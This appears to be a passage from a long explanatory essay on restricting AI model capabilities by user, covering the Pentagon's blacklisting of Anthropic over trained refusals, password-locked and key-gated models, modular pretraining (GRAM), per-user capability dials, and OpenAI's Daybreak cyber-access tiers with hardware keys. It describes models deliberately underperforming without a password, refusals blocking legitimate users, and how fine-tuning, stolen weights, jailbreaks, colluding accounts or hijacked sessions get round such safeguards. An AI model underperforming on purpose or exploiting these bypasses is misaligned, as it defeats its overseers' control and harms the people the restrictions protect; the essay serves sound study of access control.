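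By this stage, the argument had moved far from a remote kill switch. The majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", in a passage quoted by Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That could happen without anyone at Anthropic intervening. A refusal trained into a model's weights is present in every copy and works without a connection, so the model may refuse an officer who has a legitimate need. General Lemnitzer's objection to coded locks on nuclear weapons applies more strongly here, because no one can release a code to override a trained refusal in an emergency.

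Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product was not such a threat. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

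The majority is right that a vendor can limit a model through training, and a military customer has good reason to care about this whatever the vendor's motives. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The Pentagon could also have protected itself by ending the contract, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

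On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The designation, which also remained in force, bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the federal government.

### The off switch as a risk to the lawful holder

A remote off switch works against paying customers as well as thieves. A developer that can refuse to renew a hospital's lease on a model can use that power against a thief who has taken over the hospital's machines, or against the hospital in a contract dispute. Others might also gain control of the switch. A hacker could break into the developer's systems, a concern similar to NVIDIA's objection to kill switches in chips. A government could also give the developer an order, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it told Anthropic to cut off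 foreign nationals from two models.

Supporters of the Pentagon think a military customer should not have to accept this risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, Thayer (2026) objects to the operational uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection is persuasive for a switch that could stop a system in combat. Anthropic itself offered to state in the contract that it had no operational veto.

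But without the switch, Anthropic could not disable a copy of Claude's weights that an insider took from a classified network, and might never hear of the theft. The Pentagon has guards, vetted staff and isolated networks, so it may be better at preventing such a theft than Anthropic would be at responding to one. A hospital running the same model in its server room usually has none of these, so it would have more reason to accept a switch that the developer controls.

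Some of the risk to the customer comes from letting one party operate the switch alone. Requiring the customer's signature as well would reduce that risk, but a dishonest customer could then block a shutdown. A guaranteed notice period would protect a hospital from a sudden cut-off in a contract dispute, but it would give a thief the same notice unless the parties made an exception for reported theft.

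None of these arrangements would let Anthropic see what a Pentagon user was asking Claude to do. Once the customer has custody and the provider cannot see the requests, the provider has to trust the customer to keep its promise about permitted uses. Training the limits into the model makes them harder to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit has now accepted that practice as grounds for excluding a supplier.

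## Switching capabilities on and off for each user inside one model

The Pentagon got its own version of Claude, but no developer can train a separate model for every hospital, laboratory and security company that wants one. Most customers share a single model, so the provider has to decide which of the model's capabilities each customer may use. Wybitul proposed a general scheme in 2025, in which the provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each one requires. A classifier assigns the model's answer to a category, and the system releases the answer only if the user has the matching credentials.

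Wybitul would start with two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks would require proof that the user belongs to an institution. A verification company would check the user's work email address and ask an authorised representative to confirm the affiliation. The system would still refuse plainly harmful requests from everyone. The hospital's security team would verify its affiliation once, and an attacker could no longer get an exploit by inventing a good reason for wanting it.

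The classifier is the weak point because providers want it to be small and fast, and a small classifier may fail to recognise material that the larger model handles easily, such as an answer written in cipher. Wybitul therefore suggested building the check into the model. A small module would hold the virology knowledge, and a gate would switch the module on when a question required it. When the gate opened, the provider's system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing.

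Wybitul had not tested this design. Other researchers tested several ways of putting a switch inside the model, both before and after this proposal. Some of these switches hide a capability that the weights still contain, while others try to remove it.

### A secret word in the prompt

The simplest switch is a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, for example, one coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like a model with 1 billion. They built the models to find out whether safety testers could uncover a hidden ability, not to protect anything.

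A small amount of fine-tuning removed the lock. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one locked skill also unlocked others, including some behind different passwords, so a developer could not safely put virology behind one password and hacking behind another if customers could fine-tune the model.

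*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar lock for access control. An authorised user puts a key of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's question. Training on pairs of replies to each restricted question teaches the model to prefer the full answer when the key is present and a refusal without it. In a test on medical questions from an online forum, a version built on Llama 3 made this distinction almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 99.8%.

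Nobody is likely to guess the key, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible keys of that length. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. But every authorised user has the same key, and any of them could leak it. If one doctor posted it online, the developer would have to train the model to accept a new key and send it to all the other doctors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key could leak and that a fixed key is inflexible.

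*Token Inoculation* solves this problem by never giving users the key. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) add a special token to the model's vocabulary. They continue the model's training on biology papers, placing the token before the most hazardous sentences, which make up about 40% of the total. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, placing the token just before each answer. For 500 of these questions, they also include a version in which the token is absent and the model refuses.

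The token works only at the start of the model's reply, where only the provider's serving system can write it, so a user who types it into a question gains nothing. In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, typing the token raised the refusal rate on hazardous biology questions from 86.3% to 88.8%. When the software split the typed token into ordinary pieces of text, the rate reached 97.3%.

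The method reduced that model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 79.2% to 17.9%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model refused most of the questions. Its average accuracy on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Standard refusal training blocked more of the hazardous questions but reduced that average to 47.9%.

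Results varied between models. Llama 3.1-8B still answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly, and its average on ordinary ones fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to write its own answers instead of choosing from options, it refused 30% of ordinary virology questions. With standard refusal training the rate was 48%, but either rate would frustrate a virologist.

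Lee and colleagues deliberately keep the hazardous knowledge in the model. In a controlled experiment, versions that retained more of it were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering related harmless ones. They designed the method to keep the token away from the public. A provider could extend it so that the serving system writes the token for vetted accounts and stops as soon as a customer reports a stolen login.

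None of these methods keeps the restricted capability from someone who steals the weights. Password-locked, SudoLM and Token Inoculation models must each give the restricted answer under one condition, so their weights must contain whatever is needed to produce it. Someone running a stolen copy can write any token anywhere in the text, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Lee and colleagues exclude this attacker from their claims. The tiered models of El Feghali and colleagues also give no protection once a thief knows the secret rearrangement.

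### A removable module for each domain

Leaving the restricted text out of training is robust, but each capability profile needs a separate training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that aims to get nearly the same result from one run. It was developed by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and other organisations.

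A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block called an MLP that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and places a small extra module beside it for each restricted domain. If *h* is the signal entering the block, the output is

*m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is a switch with the value 1 or 0. The core's switch is always 1. To remove virology for a user, the provider sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer, and that module contributes nothing to the answer.

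This works only if the virology knowledge ends up in the virology module. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it:

- General text trains the core and everything else the domains share, such as the attention components. In a fraction of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
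- Virology text runs through both the core and the virology module. It always trains the module, but it trains the shared parts only some of the time.
- The modules for other domains neither run nor change on virology text.

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record how its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls on each domain. This gives a curve *L*(*s*), the loss after *s* training steps. Reading the curve backwards shows how many steps the ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. The compute ratio of another model is then

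*L*⁻¹(loss of the model) / *L*⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model).

A compute ratio of 0.61 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A provider wants a ratio near 1 for the domains a user is authorised to access and as low as possible for the rest.

A model with a ratio of 0.61 retains considerable ability in the restricted domain, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. If loss fell in proportion to *s*⁻⁰·¹ (an illustrative figure), this model's loss would be only about 5% higher than that of the fully trained one. Even a model that has never seen a domain can score well above zero, because much of predicting any text depends on ordinary grammar and vocabulary. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model trained without the restricted text.

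### From children's stories to virology

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics as restricted and trained a model with 26 million parameters. With only the "Alien Encounters" module switched on, GRAM had a ratio of 0.99 on alien stories, the same as a model trained without the other three restricted topics. On stories about deadlines, whose module was switched off, GRAM's ratio was 0.61 and the separately trained model's was 0.65.

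One prompt describes a boy who wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model continued the story with a small alien in the yard when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. Without the module, the model still wrote fluently but substituted the closest remaining idea. A restricted model might likewise give a confident but wrong answer about virology, so providers should tell users when they have switched a module off.

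Choosing how much restricted text to train the core on, the part of the model that everyone gets, involves a trade-off. In the story experiment, when the core was trained on none of this text, the average ratio was 0.69 on topics that were switched off and 0.88 on topics that were switched on. When it was trained on all of it, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. The extra training helped authorised users but put much of the restricted material into the core.

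Roland and colleagues next ran a more realistic test, training models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had a module of 49 million parameters. GRAM performed about as well as separately trained models on general text and on the domains it kept, and it suppressed the other domains to a similar degree.

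A competing method trains a model on general text only, then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each domain. Given the same training compute, it did as well as GRAM on one domain at a time. But its performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked together. With four modules that can each be on or off, a provider can offer 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles.

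The reported fivefold saving in training compute covers only five of these profiles, which are general knowledge alone and general knowledge plus one of the four domains. Producing these five by leaving out data would take five full training runs, while GRAM needs one. Producing all 16 combinations by leaving out data would take 16 runs. GRAM's extra modules still take up storage, and Roland and colleagues expect that adding GRAM to a production system would take significant work.

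Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. At larger sizes, GRAM and the model trained without restricted text fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed domains but stayed close to it on general text. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which helps it in every domain, while a larger model also learns specialised facts that it can't pick up elsewhere, so removing them makes more difference.

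This trend is good news for developers of large models, but the evidence is limited because Roland and colleagues did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with the module on was unexpectedly high. They attribute this to a change in how they combined updates during training, which they had not offset by using less restricted text. Leading models are also far larger than any they tested.

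### How much an attacker can recover

To test whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, Roland and colleagues switched the modules off and fine-tuned the remaining model on text from the restricted domain. In the story test, GRAM's average ratio on restricted topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86. The ratio for models trained without those topics rose from 0.78 to 0.87, so GRAM was about as resistant to fine-tuning as they were. The ratio for an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from an already trained model, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so the method lost nearly all its effect. At 800 million parameters, fine-tuning again reversed most of the unlearning, while GRAM was much more resistant.

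The attacker in these tests had very little text. In the realistic domains, the attacker could train up to 200 times on 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. That is 1.3% of the text from each domain used to train the 800-million-parameter model. Scientific papers on viruses are easy to find, so a serious attacker could collect far more. Roland and colleagues expect such an attacker to partly recover the capability even from a model trained without it.

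The attacker's fixed budget also makes the scaling result harder to interpret. Larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but they were also trained on more domain text, while the attacker always had half a million tokens. At 5 billion parameters, that was only about 0.2% of a domain's training text. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the attacker having less data relative to the training text. A test that increased the attacker's budget with model size would be more informative.

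### Missing labels and overlapping knowledge

GRAM depends on labels, and nobody can perfectly label the huge amount of text that goes into a leading model. Roland and colleagues therefore repeated the test on models with 400 million parameters, leaving half of the text unlabelled. Methods that leave out restricted data have to treat unlabelled text as general, so they let in a lot of virology, and their ratio on the restricted domains was 0.85. GRAM ran and trained all its modules on the unlabelled text, and its ratio with the modules switched off was 0.60.

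The likely explanation is that a module that has begun to specialise in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from other virology text, even when that text is unlabelled. Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this, and they tested only missing labels, not wrong ones. A virology paper wrongly labelled as general would usually train the core with the virology module switched off, so the module would have little chance to absorb it.

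*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines the target knowledge to designated parameters, which the developer can then remove. In a test with two languages, very little information leaked into the rest of the model from text the labels had missed, which is some reassurance about wrong labels. The method also removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, with less damage to other knowledge than leaving the biology data out of training. However, it uses computing power less efficiently.

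Restricted knowledge is harder to control when it overlaps with general ability. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the two are so entangled that dividing restricted knowledge between parameters is impractical. It instead proposes steering the model's internal signals according to the user's permissions. This method needs no training but leaves the restricted knowledge in the weights. GRAM's results weaken the strongest form of this argument, because its modules separated several domains without much harm to the rest. Roland and colleagues still accept that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

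Cybersecurity is probably such a case. In Roland and colleagues' test, the restricted text was academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from more than two billion tokens of ordinary code. The compute ratio measures how well the model predicts the papers. Writing an exploit for the React flaw also takes programming skill, which a developer is unlikely to remove from a model it sells to programmers. The experiment doesn't show whether a capable coding model would fail to write that exploit without its cybersecurity module. The researchers also did not test the effect of further training the model to follow instructions, which every commercial provider does.

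GRAM can't be applied to a finished model without training it again from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge within an existing *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Hazardous text trains only a designated group of experts, while general text trains only the others and can't be routed to the designated group. The general experts then gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already held, because they no longer use it. The attention components and other shared parts stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably remain after the designated experts are removed.

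### Turning down parts of a finished model

Another approach leaves the knowledge where it is and limits how much of the model each user can run. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, take its name, *least privilege*, from the security principle that people should have only the access their task requires. They replace some of the model's tables of weights with approximations built from an ordered list of components. At level *g*, the model uses only the first *g* components:

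*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*g*A*g,

where each *BA* is one component. Further training teaches the model to work at different levels, and the provider can then turn the level up or down for any request. In a model with half a billion parameters, Rauba and colleagues found settings that reduced accuracy in chemistry with little effect on other subjects. They warn that clever prompts or fine-tuning might recover what the setting suppresses, and that a provider could use the same controls for hidden censorship.

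*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) gives each user a permanent setting of this kind. Its version of Qwen3-1.7B, another Alibaba model, has 84 dials with ten levels each, giving 10⁸⁴ possible settings. The developer adapts the model once, then searches for a setting that lowers a user's scores on forbidden subjects without changing the user's scores on other subjects. Adding a user requires another search but no retraining. The whole process took about 45 GPU-hours, far less than training a model from scratch.

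If a user is subject to two restrictions, the system sets each dial to the lower of the two levels.

Users can get around their individual restrictions by sharing answers. Suppose a hospital's account has cybersecurity but not virology, and a laboratory's account has virology but not cybersecurity. Their users can get answers on both by asking each question from the account with access to that subject. Vanagas and colleagues prove that such a group does at least as well on each subject as the member who is best at it. To judge what the group might do, they test the model with each dial at the highest level that any member has. In their experiment, the biology and cybersecurity restrictions turned down entirely different dials, so a group with one member under each restriction was equivalent to a user of the unrestricted model.

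GRAM has the same problem, since a member who has a module switched on can use it for the whole group. The provider would have to notice that the accounts are cooperating, or withhold the capability from all of them.

### What the restrictions did to Qwen3-1.7B

Vanagas and colleagues used half of their test questions to search for settings and looked at the other half only once, to check the results. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on hazardous questions from WMDP and on related college subjects. The last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity, where lower is better.

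| Restriction | Hazardous questions, search half | Hazardous questions, held-out half | College subjects, held-out half | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 times |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.10 times |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 (a gain) | 0.6 | 1.12 times |
| All three combined | Biology 8.6, chemistry 6.1, cybersecurity 2.3 | Biology 6.1, chemistry 9.0, cybersecurity 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.37 times |

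On the half of the questions not used in the search, the effect on biology halved, the effect on chemistry fell by two-thirds, and the cybersecurity restriction did nothing useful. The search had partly found settings that happened to suit the questions it used. Vanagas and colleagues report this and reject two conclusions they would have drawn from the search half alone.

Even the better results are too weak to provide protection. On held-out questions about hazardous biology, the biology restriction lowered the model's accuracy only from about 65% to about 61%, while guessing would give 25%.

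The little suppression there was mostly survived when restrictions were combined. On the held-out half, combining restrictions usually made a forbidden subject slightly harder to access, and no combination restored more than 2.4 points. Combining them did more harm to the model's usefulness. Vanagas and colleagues allowed a single restriction to raise perplexity by at most 10%, a limit the cybersecurity setting slightly exceeded, but all three together raised it by 37%.

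The damage was clearer in another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Each restriction alone changed its accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and law, by at most 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by about 17 points.

This can happen even when the effects just add up. Suppose the correct answer to a history question leads the next-best one by 3 units, and each of two restrictions reduces the lead by 2. Either restriction alone leaves the correct answer ahead by 1, but both together put it behind by 1, so the model gets the question wrong. If every question were like this, two restrictions that did no measurable harm separately would together reduce the score to zero. Vanagas and colleagues use this argument to prove that the damage each restriction does alone sets no general limit on the damage they do together. A provider therefore has to test every combination it offers,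 which makes mixing restrictions freely less convenient.

### Lost accounts and stolen copies

A provider that controls the switch can respond to a stolen login by turning off only the restricted capability. If the identity service goes down, the provider could turn off the restricted modules for every account. A hospital would then lose the virology capability but could still use the rest of the model, instead of losing the service altogether.

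Vanagas and colleagues assume that users see only answers and never touch the weights, because a thief with the weights could turn every dial back up. GRAM can offer more protection against theft, but only if the thief's copy lacks the module. The convenient way to serve many customers is to keep the core and all the modules together on each machine and set the switches for each request. A thief who copies everything from such a machine gets every capability and control of the switches.

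If the developer has deleted the virology module from a copy, a thief who takes that copy has roughly what they would have if they had stolen a model trained without the virology papers. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could publish open-weight models in this form. On the evidence so far, the deletion would be a real obstacle to someone trying to retrain the model with a few hundred passages of text, but a much smaller one to someone with a library of papers and the computing power to use them. It would not remove skills that the core had learned from general text.

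A provider that wants this benefit has to store the modules separately and load them only on machines that serve vetted customers, perhaps using attested key release. The modules would need careful guarding because their small size makes them quicker to steal. In the 800-million-parameter test, each made up about 5% of the full weights. If that share held for a one-terabyte model, a thief who already had the core could copy the missing module over a one-megabit-per-second connection in under five days, compared with 93 days for the whole model.

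## OpenAI's Daybreak programme and its hardware security keys

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted users more help with hacking tasks than other users get. OpenAI runs several models, some of which refuse less than others, and decides which of them each account may use and how strictly to filter its requests. GRAM instead switches modules on and off inside one model. Anyone who takes over a Daybreak member's account could also gain its permissions, so in 2026 OpenAI began to require individual members to have a hardware security key.

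### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the original pilot on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity ability, one level below "Critical" in its risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. Defenders' requests can also look suspicious, so the pilot let individuals verify their identity to reduce this rerouting. A few organisations could get more permissive models.

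In April OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. In May it introduced the name Daybreak for a wider set of security products built on the same scheme. By then the scheme had hundreds of organisations and thousands of individual defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. The members included Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. In June OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. These three gave different answers to the request for a React exploit.

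OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including finding unknown flaws and building exploits. OpenAI listed the permissions below at the end of November. Sol, Terra, Luna and Astra are different models within a generation, and Astra is the strongest.

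| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in organisations approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
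| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already had approval |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals, but individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Blue access has also lagged behind the newest models. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it would open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers and then to Blue users. Three months later, most Blue users still had standard safeguards on Astra.

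Approved users still have to turn on their access. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they have to switch on Daybreak before making a request, and software that uses the newer models through the API has to name the tier in its request. This makes accidental use less likely, but a thief can turn on access as easily as the owner.

### Willingness and skill

OpenAI built a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to measure the difference between the tiers. The score is how often a model responds, instead of refusing, when asked for help with tasks such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards responded to 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol, responded to 95.0%. The previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, responded to 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

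These figures measure refusals, and the two models differ much less in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder test of exploiting V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, when each model had 300 turns.

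With Daybreak Blue, Sol completed 2.0% of the requests in the refusal test, hardly more than without it. OpenAI uses classifiers outside the model to screen requests, and also trains the model itself to refuse some of them. Blue removes the classifiers, but the trained refusals still stop nearly every request in this test. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a Mac program that gets around the operating system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol refused with or without Blue.

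A stolen Blue account could still be dangerous. The test concentrates on the kinds of request that the general model has learned to decline. Sol had Blue access when it achieved its good result on V8, so the model builds exploits for Blue users in at least some settings.

GPT-6 Cyber is a different case because users with access get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI introduced it on 5 November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws. OpenAI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Before the launch, GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

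### The UK test of the Astra models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, has tested Astra with its safeguards off. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In April Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

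Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate Windows networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The model started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the company but no login for its Windows systems. Its only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

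Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

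A real attack would be harder. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

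AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all make an attack more effective than its test. A thief with a stolen Red account would face some safeguards that AISI had turned off, but might also get GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates above GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. At these prices, cost would probably do little to stop anyone who got past the safeguards.

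An attacker may also try to trick the model from an ordinary account. OpenAI tested this with a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers outside the model have to catch the rest. An attacker who could reliably get past both the refusals and the classifiers wouldn't need to steal a Daybreak account.

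### How a hardware key proves its presence

Individual members of Daybreak must turn on OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. Users sign in with *passkeys* instead. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key signs messages, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures.

Daybreak requires members to have at least one passkey on a physical security key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for signing in without a password. The passkey's private key must never leave that device. Many passkeys are stored on a phone or in a password manager, which may copy them to the owner's other devices, and OpenAI does not accept these as meeting the requirement.

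Registering a key works like this:

1. OpenAI's website asks the browser for a new passkey and sends a random challenge. The user connects the hardware key and touches it.
2. The hardware key creates a passkey for that website alone. It stores the private half and sends OpenAI the public half.
3. It also sends an attestation, a statement of its make and model signed with a secret that the manufacturer built in. OpenAI checks the signature and whether it accepts that model.

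At each later sign-in:

1. OpenAI sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The browser passes on the challenge with the address of the website it is actually connected to. The key looks for a passkey belonging to that website and, once the user touches it, signs the reply.
3. OpenAI checks the signature with the public half it stored earlier. It also checks that the reply contains the right challenge and its own web address.

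Suppose a security researcher follows a link to a perfect copy of OpenAI's sign-in page. The researcher might type in an old password, but the account no longer accepts it. If OpenAI still used codes sent by text message, the fake site could ask for one and pass it to the real site within seconds. The hardware key prevents this even if the researcher notices nothing wrong, because the browser gives it the fake site's address and the key has no passkey for that address. Even a signature made for the fake site would fail OpenAI's check.

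The attestation resembles the signed report that a GPU sends before it receives the key to a model's weights, but it covers much less. It shows that the passkey is on an approved type of device, but it doesn't show anything about the laptop the device is plugged into. OpenAI currently rejects two security key models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

This protection may have a gap. Advanced Account Security requires two sign-in methods, and OpenAI lets Daybreak members use an ordinary passkey as the second. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members must sign in with the hardware-backed passkey, but OpenAI's instructions require only that the account has a hardware-backed passkey, and let members keep other passkeys for signing in. If those other passkeys also open Daybreak, a thief who broke into a member's password manager could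 get in without the hardware key.

Users tap their YubiKey at sign-in, after which an agent may work for hours, so the tap is not evidence that the user approved what the agent did later. In an announcement carried by Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* (2026), Yubico, which makes the key, overstates what the tap can do by presenting it as a way to ensure that a verified human authorises an AI's high-consequence actions.

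### Lost keys and stolen sessions

A member who loses a hardware key can sign in with another registered key or passkey. Someone who has lost them all needs a *recovery key*, a single-use code they saved when turning on Advanced Account Security. After the member enters it, OpenAI waits 48 hours before allowing the recovery. Support staff cannot skip the wait, reset the password or add a new sign-in method. Anyone who has also lost their recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

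These rules are strict because attackers often use account recovery to get around a strong login. A thief who controls the victim's email or phone number can use it to reset the account, so OpenAI turned off recovery by email and phone. Attackers also trick support workers into handing over accounts, which Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) gives as a reason to leave recovery to the user.

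Starting a recovery doesn't itself remove Daybreak access. An honest researcher therefore doesn't have to apply again, but someone who finds the recovery keys could take over an account with its permissions intact. The 48-hour wait gives the owner time to notice. An owner who suspects that someone else has the recovery keys can replace them, which makes the old ones useless.

Approval can lapse if the member turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key on the account. The member keeps the account, its chats and ordinary model access. To regain Daybreak access, the member must fix the problem, verify their identity again and pass another review.

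This gives a member with only one hardware key a reason to delay removing it from the account after losing it. Removing it at once is safest, in case somebody finds it, but that leaves the account without a qualifying key, so the member could lose access and have to reapply. Someone in the middle of urgent work may leave the key on the account and hope it is only misplaced. A second hardware key costs little and removes the problem, but OpenAI does not require one.

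A thief who takes a signed-in laptop doesn't need the security key. Malware can also bypass the key by copying the *session token*, the small piece of data a website uses to recognise a browser that has already signed in. Advanced Account Security shortens these sessions, so a stolen one expires sooner. It also emails the owner about new logins, although a thief using an existing session may not trigger that warning.

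The owner can log out every device remotely, but OpenAI warns that this may take up to 30 minutes. That is a small part of the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed in AISI's test, but the owner may take much longer to notice the theft. If a signed-in laptop were stolen from an office on Friday evening and the owner didn't notice until Monday morning, the thief would have about 60 hours, unless the session expired first. The owner also has to sign in on another device to log the laptop out, so it is safer to keep at least one passkey away from the laptop.

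### The route for organisations

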